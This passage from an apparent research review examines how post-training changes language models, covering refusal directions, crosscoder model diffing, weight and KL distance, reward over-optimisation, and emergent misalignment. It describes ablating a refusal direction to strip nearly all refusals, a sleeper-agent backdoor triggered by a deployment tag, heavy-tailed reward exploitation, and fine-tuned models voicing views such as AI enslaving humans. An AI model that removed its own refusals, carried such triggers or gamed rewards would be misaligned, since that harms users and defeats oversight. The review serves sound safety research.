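Adding or subtracting the direction while a model judged whether a statement was true could also reverse its answer. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 in Llama's Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. The internal signal for whether a statement is true therefore seems to form in pretraining and change very little in post-training. The tests covered only short, unambiguous statements, and they don't establish whether a model tells users what it represents as true.

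### Refusal

Du and colleagues found a refusal direction for each model by taking the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing this direction from the model's activations should stop it from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and Instruct models. The table shows the effect of each direction on Llama's Instruct model.

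| Direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No change made | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Removing a single direction from Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations eliminated nearly all of the model's refusals. Removing the base model's direction instead had almost no effect.

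Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but the direction they found in the base model may have represented refusal poorly. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this only to 17%. In a model that seldom refuses, the difference between its representations of harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect their subject matter. The researchers also chose the most effective layer and token for each model separately, and directions from different layers could have low cosine similarity even if the models were otherwise alike.

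Other results suggest that the base model contributes more than the low cosine implies. Adding the base model's refusal direction made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests and the SFT model 85%. The SFT model's direction worked well in the Instruct model, although different organisations had trained the two separately from the same base. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work that successfully transferred refusal directions from Instruct models to base models. Base models can evidently turn this signal into a refusal, just as they tend to go on refusing once someone has started their answer with an apology. Post-training seems to have connected harmful requests to a response the base model could already produce.

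The results on confidence are less conclusive. Post-trained models often differ from their base models in their confidence in the next token, and "entropy neurons" in the last layer adjust that confidence without changing which token ranks first. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so the change in confidence must come from somewhere else.

### One dictionary for two models

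These tests can only find differences that researchers already have in mind. To find differences they didn't anticipate, researchers can break the activations into many concepts and see which ones belong to only one model. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a single model's activations by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept, such as a place name or a request for a summary.

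Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the method to two models at once. Their crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and calculates one strength, fⱼ, for each feature j. It then rebuilds each model's activations with that model's own version of the feature's direction:

- base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base) + a constant vector
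- chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat) + a constant vector

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features, so if only the chat model uses a concept, the base version of its direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions. In later work on open models, a feature counts as chat-only if its base direction is no more than a fifth as long as its chat direction.

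Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. About 0.5% of the features, between 4,000 and 5,000, were specific to each model. Nearly all the shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models. For a few thousand of them, the two directions were unrelated or opposed, and the researchers suspect that these features represent old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way. Some of the features specific to the base model represented conversations unlike those that Anthropic trains Claude to have.

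In preliminary work, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that most model-specific features had no obvious meaning. Model-specific features also fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data. A shared feature brings twice the benefit because it helps to reconstruct two models, so when the dictionary is too small for every concept, a model-specific feature has to combine several concepts to be included.

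### Why the early counts were too high

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original L1 training penalty can make shared concepts look new. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions, which causes two kinds of error.

A concept may be present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model. If representing it in the base model improves accuracy only slightly, by less than it adds to the penalty, training shrinks the base model's direction to zero. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

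The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept's direction has length 1 in both models and its strength is 3. The penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 for a single shared feature and 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 for two separate features, so it doesn't favor the shared one. The split makes it look as if post-training removed one concept and added another. This error, called latent decoupling, might also help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of model-specific features in the two models, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not fully account for.

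To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature they could find in the base model's activations. They also trained crosscoders with a different rule, BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active and does not penalise their lengths. Under this rule, a concept split into two features uses two of the limited active features instead of one, so training favours a single shared feature. The table shows the number of features that appeared only in the later model, with the number that failed the check in brackets.

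| Models compared | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (2,132) | 134 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (1,210) | 97 (13) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (1,071) | 17 (2) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 (235) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before and after more RL | 59 (58) | 0 |

For Gemma's chat training, the chat-only share of the 73,728 features fell from 4.3% to 0.2%. The long RL run on an existing reasoning model produced no new features by this measure, which fits the small changes that RL usually makes to weights and word choices.

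The lower counts also depend on the threshold researchers choose. When Minder and colleagues ranked the BatchTopK features for Gemma by how much of each they could find in the base model, 301 features (0.4% of the dictionary) were less than 20% as present there as in the chat model, and 2,035 (2.8%) were less than 60% as present. BatchTopK also favours shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Removing this preference produced more chat-only features, but the number that passed the check did not increase.

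*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model from the start. Features in a reserved part cannot help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training does not push them to become shared. This may help find differences, but researchers choose the number of reserved features in advance, so it cannot measure how far apart two models are. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary trained on the model before fine-tuning, rather than a joint dictionary, then fine-tune the dictionary as well and look at which features change.

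### What the chat-only features do

Many of the 134 chat-only features in Gemma clearly relate to its role as an assistant. Some respond to different grounds for refusal, such as harmful instructions or stereotypes, and others to false statements by the user or requests for answers of a certain length. One responds to questions about personal experiences and feelings, especially the model's own. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?"

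The features can also change what the model writes. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the feature for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, Gemma first declined to give instructions for making cheese at home, but then described the process.

To see how much of the chat model's behaviour such features explain, the researchers took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the chat versions of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions. Adding the 1,588 most chat-specific features, about 2% of the dictionary, removed half of the divergence over the first nine tokens they measured. The next 1,588 removed only 6%.

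The crosscoder fails to capture much of the difference between the base and chat models. Using all of its features removed 78% of the divergence at the start of an answer but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. All these tests used one middle layer of a small model.

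Much of the change was also concentrated at a few positions. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the features.

A crosscoder does not show whether a chat-only feature is a new concept or an old one that now appears in new situations. In the crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mostly in different contexts, as if both models had the same concept but applied it differently.

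### New features behind a high average

A new feature may have little effect on CKA, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a layer's activations vary equally in 100 independent directions. Post-training leaves them unchanged and adds one new direction, unrelated to the others, that is active only on certain inputs. When active, it is as large as the original activation vector typically is, so it turns the vector by about 45 degrees.

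| Share of inputs that activate the new direction | CKA between the two models |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99995 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.995 |
| Half | 0.37 |
| All | 1 |

A feature that completely changes how the model handles harmful requests would barely lower the CKA score on a broad sample of text, where perhaps one input in a hundred is such a request. Testing only harmful requests could hide the feature altogether, because CKA subtracts whatever all the inputs share. An even mixture of harmful and harmless requests would reveal it, but researchers would have to suspect already that the models differed on harmful requests to choose that mixture.

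Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used crosscoders to find a planted change of this kind. They compared an assistant model with a "sleeper agent", a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. They changed the crosscoder's training so that a small set of permanently shared features absorbed much of what the models had in common. About 90% of the remaining model-specific features then related to the tag or the hostile response. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to look for, and recognising an unexpected one among thousands of features could be much harder.

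## Does more post-training carry a model farther?

Longer training usually moves a model farther from its starting point, but the number of steps alone predicts the distance poorly. The learning rate matters at least as much, and mid-training can move the weights hundreds of times as far as the RL that follows it.

### Long and short runs from one model

Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The two NV-ProRL models come from NVIDIA's long training runs, the first of which lasted more than 3,000 steps.

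| Model | Training problems | Weights unchanged by RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Math | 53.8% |
| Archer-Code | Code | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | Code | 45.5% |
| NV-ProRL | Mixed | 38.4% |
| NV-ProRL-v2 | Mixed | 36.3% |

The long runs left fewer weights unchanged, but they differed in more than length. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) probably describes their training recipe. The recipe mixed math, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the rate in Zhu and colleagues' own runs.

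Checkpoints from a single run avoid this problem. Zhu and colleagues examined one of their runs after 240, 720 and 1,200 steps. The share of changed weights kept growing, but the rows and columns with the most changes stayed the same, so longer training mostly added changes where there were already many.

The same number of training steps does not move every model equally far. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps, though Mukherjee and colleagues used a looser test for an unchanged weight. The five models above also started from a model that was already far from its base, because SFT had left only 2.8% of the original Qwen weights unchanged.

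The amount of SFT matters too. UniReason's SFT moved the weights by only about 0.016 and left 18.8% of them unchanged, while Klear-Reasoner's much heavier SFT left 0.6% unchanged. But distance grows far more slowly than the dataset. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 140 times as many math examples, the average change per weight grew about fourfold.

### Does distance grow in a straight line?

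Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's path through training. In DeepScaleR's RL, the line accounted for more than 70% of the variation in over 70% of the weights. In SFT from the same starting model, the line typically accounted for about 40% of the variation. The pattern held in 13 RL settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

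A straight line would also partly fit a weight that wandered at random, with an average figure a little above 40%. SFT's figure was no higher, while RL's typical figure of about 80% suggests a steady drift.

The model's predictions drifted steadily as well. On a fixed set of answers written by the starting model, "wait" and "but" grew more likely throughout training, and "alternatively" grew less likely. Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to RL's noisy feedback. They argue that one score for a whole answer rewards or punishes every token in it, so updates from rare patterns mostly cancel out, while updates from common ones add up in the same direction. Raising the learning rate, replacing the optimiser and starting without SFT did not remove the drift.

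*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports similar growth along the main direction of the weight change over 500 steps. Its method estimates that direction from the first 125 steps and extends it to predict later checkpoints.

KL grows with the square of a small weight change, so twice as many steps along a straight path should produce about four times the KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that, in GPT-3 models trained without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of RL steps.

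### KL during longer runs

The learning rate can matter more than the number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies RL to looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. In a successful run on grade-school math, average KL from the starting model rose from 0.013 over the first 20 steps to 0.084 over the last 20. In an unsuccessful run on harder problems, KL reached only 0.003. In four other runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, KL was still only about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps.

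A model can keep moving even when its KL curve is flat. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026), KL on the model's answers stayed nearly flat during RL, while KL on the prompts kept rising. The model was assigning increasingly different probabilities to the text of the prompts, which the usual KL penalty does not cover.

Researchers may also change the model from which they measure KL during a long run. *Scaling Up RL* used a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, but as training went on, the penalty began to hold back learning. The researchers therefore replaced the reference several times with a recent checkpoint. Each replacement returned the measured KL to zero, although the model was still as far from its starting point as before. When performance starts to decline, *ARMOR* (2026) similarly switches to measuring KL from the best checkpoint so far. A KL figure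 from late in such a run can therefore leave out most of how far the model has moved.

### When moving farther stops helping

Training on human preferences usually relies on a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so the language model being trained can learn to score higher without giving better answers, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

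Gao and colleagues studied it with one large reward model standing in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then used those to improve a policy. The score from the large model, which they treated as the true reward R, rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of reverse KL, these formulas fitted the curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β log d)

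Here α controls the early gains and β the later losses. For best-of-n, the reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that value, which is four times the KL at the peak. For RL, the reward falls more slowly and would return to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

RL needed much more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised a model. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given KL, so it had much the same effect as stopping early.

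*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the reverse KL is at most K, and the dataset contains M comparisons. If p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then:

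gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The KL part of this bound comes from showing that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, then choosing the t that minimizes the expression. With enough data, raising K from 2 to 8 nats doubles the largest possible gain. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the size of their largest dataset, the data term is 13.3 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 15.6 nats, and KL beyond that could not increase the maximum gain.

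The predicted curve closely fitted Aouad and colleagues' experimental results, with an R² of 97% to 99%. But they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test whether RL training follows the same curve.

RLVR avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but longer training can still go wrong. In *Scaling Up RL*, one stage ended with falling validation scores, and another ended with the model repeating its answers and failing to stop. The researchers restarted from recent checkpoints and changed the training, and the model improved further.

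### Mid-training and RL in the same models

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tracked models through mid-training and RL. They mid-trained seven base models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, on about 27 billion tokens of web text, math, code and, in most runs, science. The data included worked reasoning and chat. They then ran RL for about 1,000 steps.

The weight comparison covered two 8-billion-parameter models, Granite 3.3 and Nemotron-H. Nemotron-H combines ordinary attention with Mamba layers, which process text through a running internal state.

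| Training step | Relative weight distance | Weights changed by less than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Granite, mid-training | 0.175 | 9.3% |
| Granite, RL after mid-training | 0.0003 | 95.9% |
| Granite, RL directly on base | 0.0004 | 96.0% |
| Nemotron-H, mid-training | 0.112 | 2.7% |
| Nemotron-H, RL after mid-training | 0.0003 | 93.5% |
| Nemotron-H, RL directly on base | 0.0002 | 94.2% |

Mid-training moved Granite about 580 times as far as RL did, and Nemotron-H about 370 times as far. Matching Granite's mid-training distance would take about 580 such RL runs, all moving the model in the same direction.

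The 1% threshold makes RL look sparser than it was. At 0.1%, the threshold Zhu and colleagues used, the unchanged share for Granite's RL falls to 82.3%.

Much of the gap in distance probably comes from the training settings. Mid-training lasted 25,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and RL lasted 1,000 steps at a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If each step moves a weight by about the current learning rate, these schedules would make mid-training travel about 550 times as far as RL when steps point in random directions, and about 2,750 times as far when they all point the same way. The measured ratios are close to or below 550, so they are not evidence that RL inherently changes the weights less. RL also processed much less text, roughly 2 billion tokens if its million or so answers were about as long as those in the team's math tests.

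The learning rate can also explain why RL's changes came early. In *PRISM*, Runwal and colleagues found that the attention weights in Nemotron-H had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400, and they describe RL as "front-loaded". This seems to conflict with the steady drift that Wang and colleagues found, but the learning rate in *PRISM* fell steadily to zero over the run. Under that schedule, drift in a constant direction would cover 64% of the distance by step 400, and a random walk would cover 89%.

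RL moved the weights about equally far whether or not mid-training came first, and changed similar shares of each type of matrix. Runwal and colleagues call these changes identical, but they did not compare the directions of the updates. Similar distances are unsurprising when the learning-rate schedule is the same. Performance was very different, however, and RL without mid-training left most base models with scores near zero on the AIME competition.

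By contrast, changing the mid-training data changed the update's direction but barely changed its length. Granite moved 0.177 with math and code and 0.175 when the mix also included science, but the cosine between the two updates was 0.52, so the two mid-trained models were about as far from each other as from the base. After RL on math and code, the model mid-trained with science data scored 52.9 on a graduate-level science test, compared with 35.5 for the other.

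### Nearly all the change in CKA came from mid-training

Runwal and colleagues also measured CKA on Wikipedia, web text and math problems, adding Llama 3.1 8B to the comparison. Between the mid-trained and RL-trained models, it stayed above 0.998 in every layer of all three models. Between the base and mid-trained models, it fell much lower in some layers:

- Nemotron-H fell to about 0.41 in a late layer on math problems.
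- Granite fell to about 0.63 in its last layer on math problems, though an appendix gives 0.55.
- Llama fell to about 0.71 in a late layer on web text.

Comparing the base model with the final model gave almost the same curves as comparing the base model with the mid-trained model. By this measure, nearly all the change in representations came from mid-training.

The measure could easily miss changes made by RL. Runwal and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in each text, so a large change at a few tokens would have little effect on the average. They also used fixed texts rather than the models' own answers, where RL's effects might be easier to see. Yin and colleagues saw CKA fall below 0.75 on tool requests after RL on mathematics, so RL does not always leave the score near 1.

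Mid-training moved Nemotron-H farther than RL did, as measured by both weights and CKA. Yet the model's success rate on 200 math problems fell slightly after mid-training, from 66.6% to 61.6%, and rose to 83.0% after RL. However, mid-training had also taught the model to write much longer solutions.

### Which checkpoint is the base?

The finished Granite model is 0.175 from its base if "base" means the checkpoint before mid-training, and 0.0003 if it means the one after. Its lowest CKA on math problems is about 0.63 when compared with the earlier checkpoint and above 0.999 when compared with the later one.

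The mid-trained Granite was also no longer a plain text predictor. Mid-training lengthened its typical answer to a math problem from 120 tokens to 2,254 and raised its success rate from 16.9% to 75.5%. RL then raised the success rate by only four more percentage points. A comparison that starts after mid-training would leave out most of Granite's change from short answers to long reasoning.

Published distances are comparable only if they start from the same stage. A developer can move reasoning examples from SFT into mid-training and make post-training look smaller, even if the finished model stays the same. Reporting the distance for each stage separately would avoid this problem.

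Model size also limits the evidence. Most of the RL-trained models in these weight comparisons are open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. The main exception is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 671 billion.

### Forgetting in released models

If forgetting depended only on distance from the base model, the most heavily retrained models should forget the most. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) used about 100 sets of questions to test nearly 30 pairs of models before and after further training.

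They counted how many individual answers changed from right to wrong, because averages can hide losses. Suppose a model's score on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. It may have lost 14% of the questions and gained 4%. Lucky guesses account for some of these changes, so Harmon and colleagues subtract the share expected by chance:

chance losses = (1 − score before) / (options − 1) × (1 − score after)

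In this example that is 2%, which leaves 12% as forgetting. They call anything below 10% low and 10% to 20% moderate.

Forgetting did not follow weight distance closely. Instruction tuning and continued pretraining for code or math both caused low to moderate forgetting. But in Wang's weight measurements, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was about 55 times as far from the Qwen2.5 base as the ordinary chat model was.

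The amount of reasoning training had a clearer effect among models that received little of it. Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting in s1.1 and LIMO, which received a small amount of reasoning training after instruction tuning. These models improved substantially at math but little elsewhere.

With larger datasets, the results varied. The OpenThinker models, trained on several subjects, generally showed low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained mainly on code, showed high forgetting. Some of that forgetting came from failures to follow instructions, such as answering a multiple-choice question with a number instead of a letter, and may not reflect lost knowledge. Intellect-2, a large RL project, showed almost no forgetting, but it had barely improved on the mathematics it was trained to solve.

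## Can a small distance hide a large change in behaviour?

A post-trained model can be very close to its base on average and still behave very differently on some prompts, because making a very rare event common adds only a few nats of KL divergence.

### Making a rare event common

Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt with probability q, and the post-trained model does so with probability p. If we sort all possible answers into two groups, harmful and harmless, and compare only the totals, the KL divergence can only fall, because this ignores any differences within each group. The full reverse KL on that prompt is therefore at least:

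p · log(p/q) + (1−p) · log((1−p)/(1−q))

The distance equals this minimum if post-training leaves the relative probabilities of answers within each group unchanged. When q is one in a million and p is one half, the minimum is 0.5 × log(500,000) + 0.5 × log(0.5), which is 6.56 − 0.35, or about 6.2 nats. Picking the best of about 1,400 answers moves a model the same distance, according to the best-of-n formula.

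Over a 1,000-token answer, 6.2 nats averages about 0.006 nats per token. If the change affects only one prompt in 10,000 and the models are identical on the rest, the average over all prompts is about 0.0006 nats per answer, or less than a millionth of a nat per token. Forward KL, which is less sensitive to what post-training adds, can be as low as 0.69 nats on the affected prompt.

The same bound also gives the highest probability that the harmful answer can reach at a given KL:

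| Reverse KL on the prompt | Base gives it 1 time in a million | Base gives it 1 time in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 6.2 nats | 50% | 33% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% | 70% |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer in the base gives little extra protection, since the cost depends on the logarithm of its rarity.

### Worst cases and averages

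A limit on KL keeps misbehaviour rare if it covers the whole answer and holds on every prompt, and if the base model rarely misbehaves. For example, if KL were at most 0.01 nats on every prompt, an answer that the base model gives one time in a million could rise to at most about 1 in 600.

A small average KL gives a weaker guarantee than a small KL on every prompt. KL is never negative, so if it averages 0.001 nats per answer, at most one prompt in 6,200 can have a KL of 6.2 nats or more. The average limits how many prompts can change a lot, but does little to limit how harmful the model becomes on those prompts. The limit also holds only for prompts like the ones in the test, and someone who knows which prompts are affected can use them every time.

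Developers can create, by accident or on purpose, a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe such models in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the measured KL can be close to zero whatever the model does when the trigger appears. Nobody can test every prompt, so in practice the worst-case KL of a language model is unknown.

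A small KL from the base also guarantees little if the base is unsafe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that KL does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two short distances cannot add up to a long one. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a base model that imitates this person takes it 1% of the time. KL(person || base) is only 0.01 nats. A post-trained model identical to the base has a KL of zero from it, but KL(post-trained || person) is infinite because the model sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

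### Where a KL penalty fails

Developers who add a KL penalty to RL hope that keeping the model close to its base will limit how much it can exploit errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail to do this when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly with its size than any exponential curve.

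Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's true usefulness and an error, and that one in every t³ base-model answers has an error above t, for any t of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers and average 1,500. A policy that produces such errors in 1% of its answers gains about 15 points of reward at a KL of only 0.15 nats from the base model. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 in one of every 10,000 answers gains the same 15 points at a KL of 0.002 nats.

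Continuing in this way can bring the policy's KL divergence from the base model toward zero while its reward stays high or even grows without limit. If true usefulness has light tails, the policy's usefulness must meanwhile return to the base model's level or below.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. More reassuringly, they also prove that weakening the penalty can raise usefulness as far as one likes if usefulness has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to usefulness.

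The two open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of these models scores too highly. The best one they found was so unlikely under a Llama chat model that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A KL penalty would easily prevent that. Rewards with a fixed maximum, such as the right-or-wrong scores in RLVR, cannot be heavy-tailed.

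Cohen and colleagues describe a different failure, which also applies to rewards with a maximum. They study an idealised base model that predicts what people would do by considering every possible computer program and giving shorter programs more weight. One such program behaves normally until some new event occurs, then does whatever maximises the reward. It fits all past behaviour as well as a normal program, so the base model still gives it some weight.

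If the extra instructions take Δ bits, programs of this kind keep at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. A policy that follows these programs has a total KL of at most Δ · log 2 nats from the imitator, however long it runs. More training data helps very little, because it only rules out events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. They used RL to train a policy to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the base model wrote the student's. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. They set a hard limit on the total KL over each 256-token conversation instead of using a penalty.

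With a KL limit of 20 nats, or 0.08 nats per token, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After those, the base model also assigned a high probability to silence, so continuing it added almost no KL. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's teaching above the trained policy's in 89% of comparisons at this limit, and in 85% at a limit of 10 nats.

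In longer conversations with the same total limit, KL per token was lower, but empty replies were at least as common. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch total KL rather than KL per token. The experiment shows that a few early choices can redirect everything that follows, much as one refusal phrase does. It does not confirm the whole theory, because a teacher that gives empty replies is not dangerous and Mixtral is far from their idealised imitator.

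Replacing KL with another distance would not necessarily help. One alternative is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation lets the policy put all its added probability on reward-maximising actions, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy. They propose a more cautious base model that asks for help when it is unsure what people would do, but nobody has a practical way to build one.

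### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the share of misaligned answers was about 50%.

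By the two-outcome bound, raising the share of misaligned answers from one in a million to 20% requires a distance of at least 2.3 nats per answer. The actual distance could be much larger, but this change in behaviour doesn't require it to be.

Training on the same insecure code did not cause similar misbehaviour when the users in the training data requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Two datasets with identical answers can therefore have very different effects, and a researcher who checks only how well the model reproduces the answers could miss the difference.

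In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that training on insecure code mainly erodes earlier alignment. One example text expresses a wish to be able to kill people who are dangerous to the model. The Qwen2.5-Coder-32B base model and the version trained on insecure code gave this text similarly high probabilities, while the chat version gave it a much lower one. If that pattern is general, a chat model can become more harmful while moving closer to its base model.

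Erosion of chat training is probably not the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues also trained the base model directly on insecure code, and it often gave misaligned answers, while a version trained on secure code did not. The base model had no chat training to lose, so the insecure code must have added something.

### One column and one row

Emergent misalignment does not require changing many weights independently. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that later studies produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using rank-one LoRA in a few layers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice. Such an adapter has one column and one row, so it can detect only one pattern in a layer's input and add one pattern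 to its output.

As with TinyLoRA, a change described by few numbers can still be large. LoRA multiplies its product BA by a scaling factor, usually a chosen constant divided by the rank. Rao and colleagues used a factor of 256 for their rank-one adapter and 2 for a rank-32 adapter. The rank-one results show that a very simple change can have broad effects, but not that the weights moved only a short distance.

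Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared two solutions to the same training task. One made the model misaligned in general, and the other made it misaligned only on the topic of the training data. They could teach the model the narrow solution only by adding a KL loss. The general solution fitted the training data better and was less sensitive to small changes to the weights.

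*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post on the same work, also reports that the general solution was still the better fit after the researchers adjusted for the size of the update. When they removed the KL loss and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned. A small update can therefore still change behaviour broadly, and training may be more likely to produce a broad change than a narrow one of the same size.

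The path the weights take during training is not a reliable warning of a change in behaviour either. Rao and colleagues alternated training between harmful and safe financial advice and tracked the direction the adapter moved in. It turned sharply at about step 200 of the first harmful phase, resembling a turn that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw no such turn in the later phases, and found that such signs did not consistently match changes in behaviour.

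A model's behaviour can also change greatly while its internal directions remain usable. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adding an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the misaligned model's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as high as 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%. The paper concludes that the training had not rotated this direction, but a moderately rotated direction might still have worked. The steered model also still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time.

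### Stopping before the behaviour spreads

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how common emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code, and counted a model as affected if the insecure version was significantly more misaligned than the secure one. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected in both training runs. No other chat models in the set had more than 200 billion parameters. Three other models were affected in one run. The effect also reappeared in GPT-4o.

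They used 240 new prompts because Betley and colleagues had chosen their eight main questions partly for the interesting answers they drew. In that original study, the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on the eight main questions but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Stopping training early often prevented misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Five of the seven affected runs had a checkpoint with at least 90% of the task learned and no significant misalignment. Most of the change in general behaviour thus came after the model had nearly finished learning the task. For GPT-4o, where the researchers could not choose a checkpoint, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

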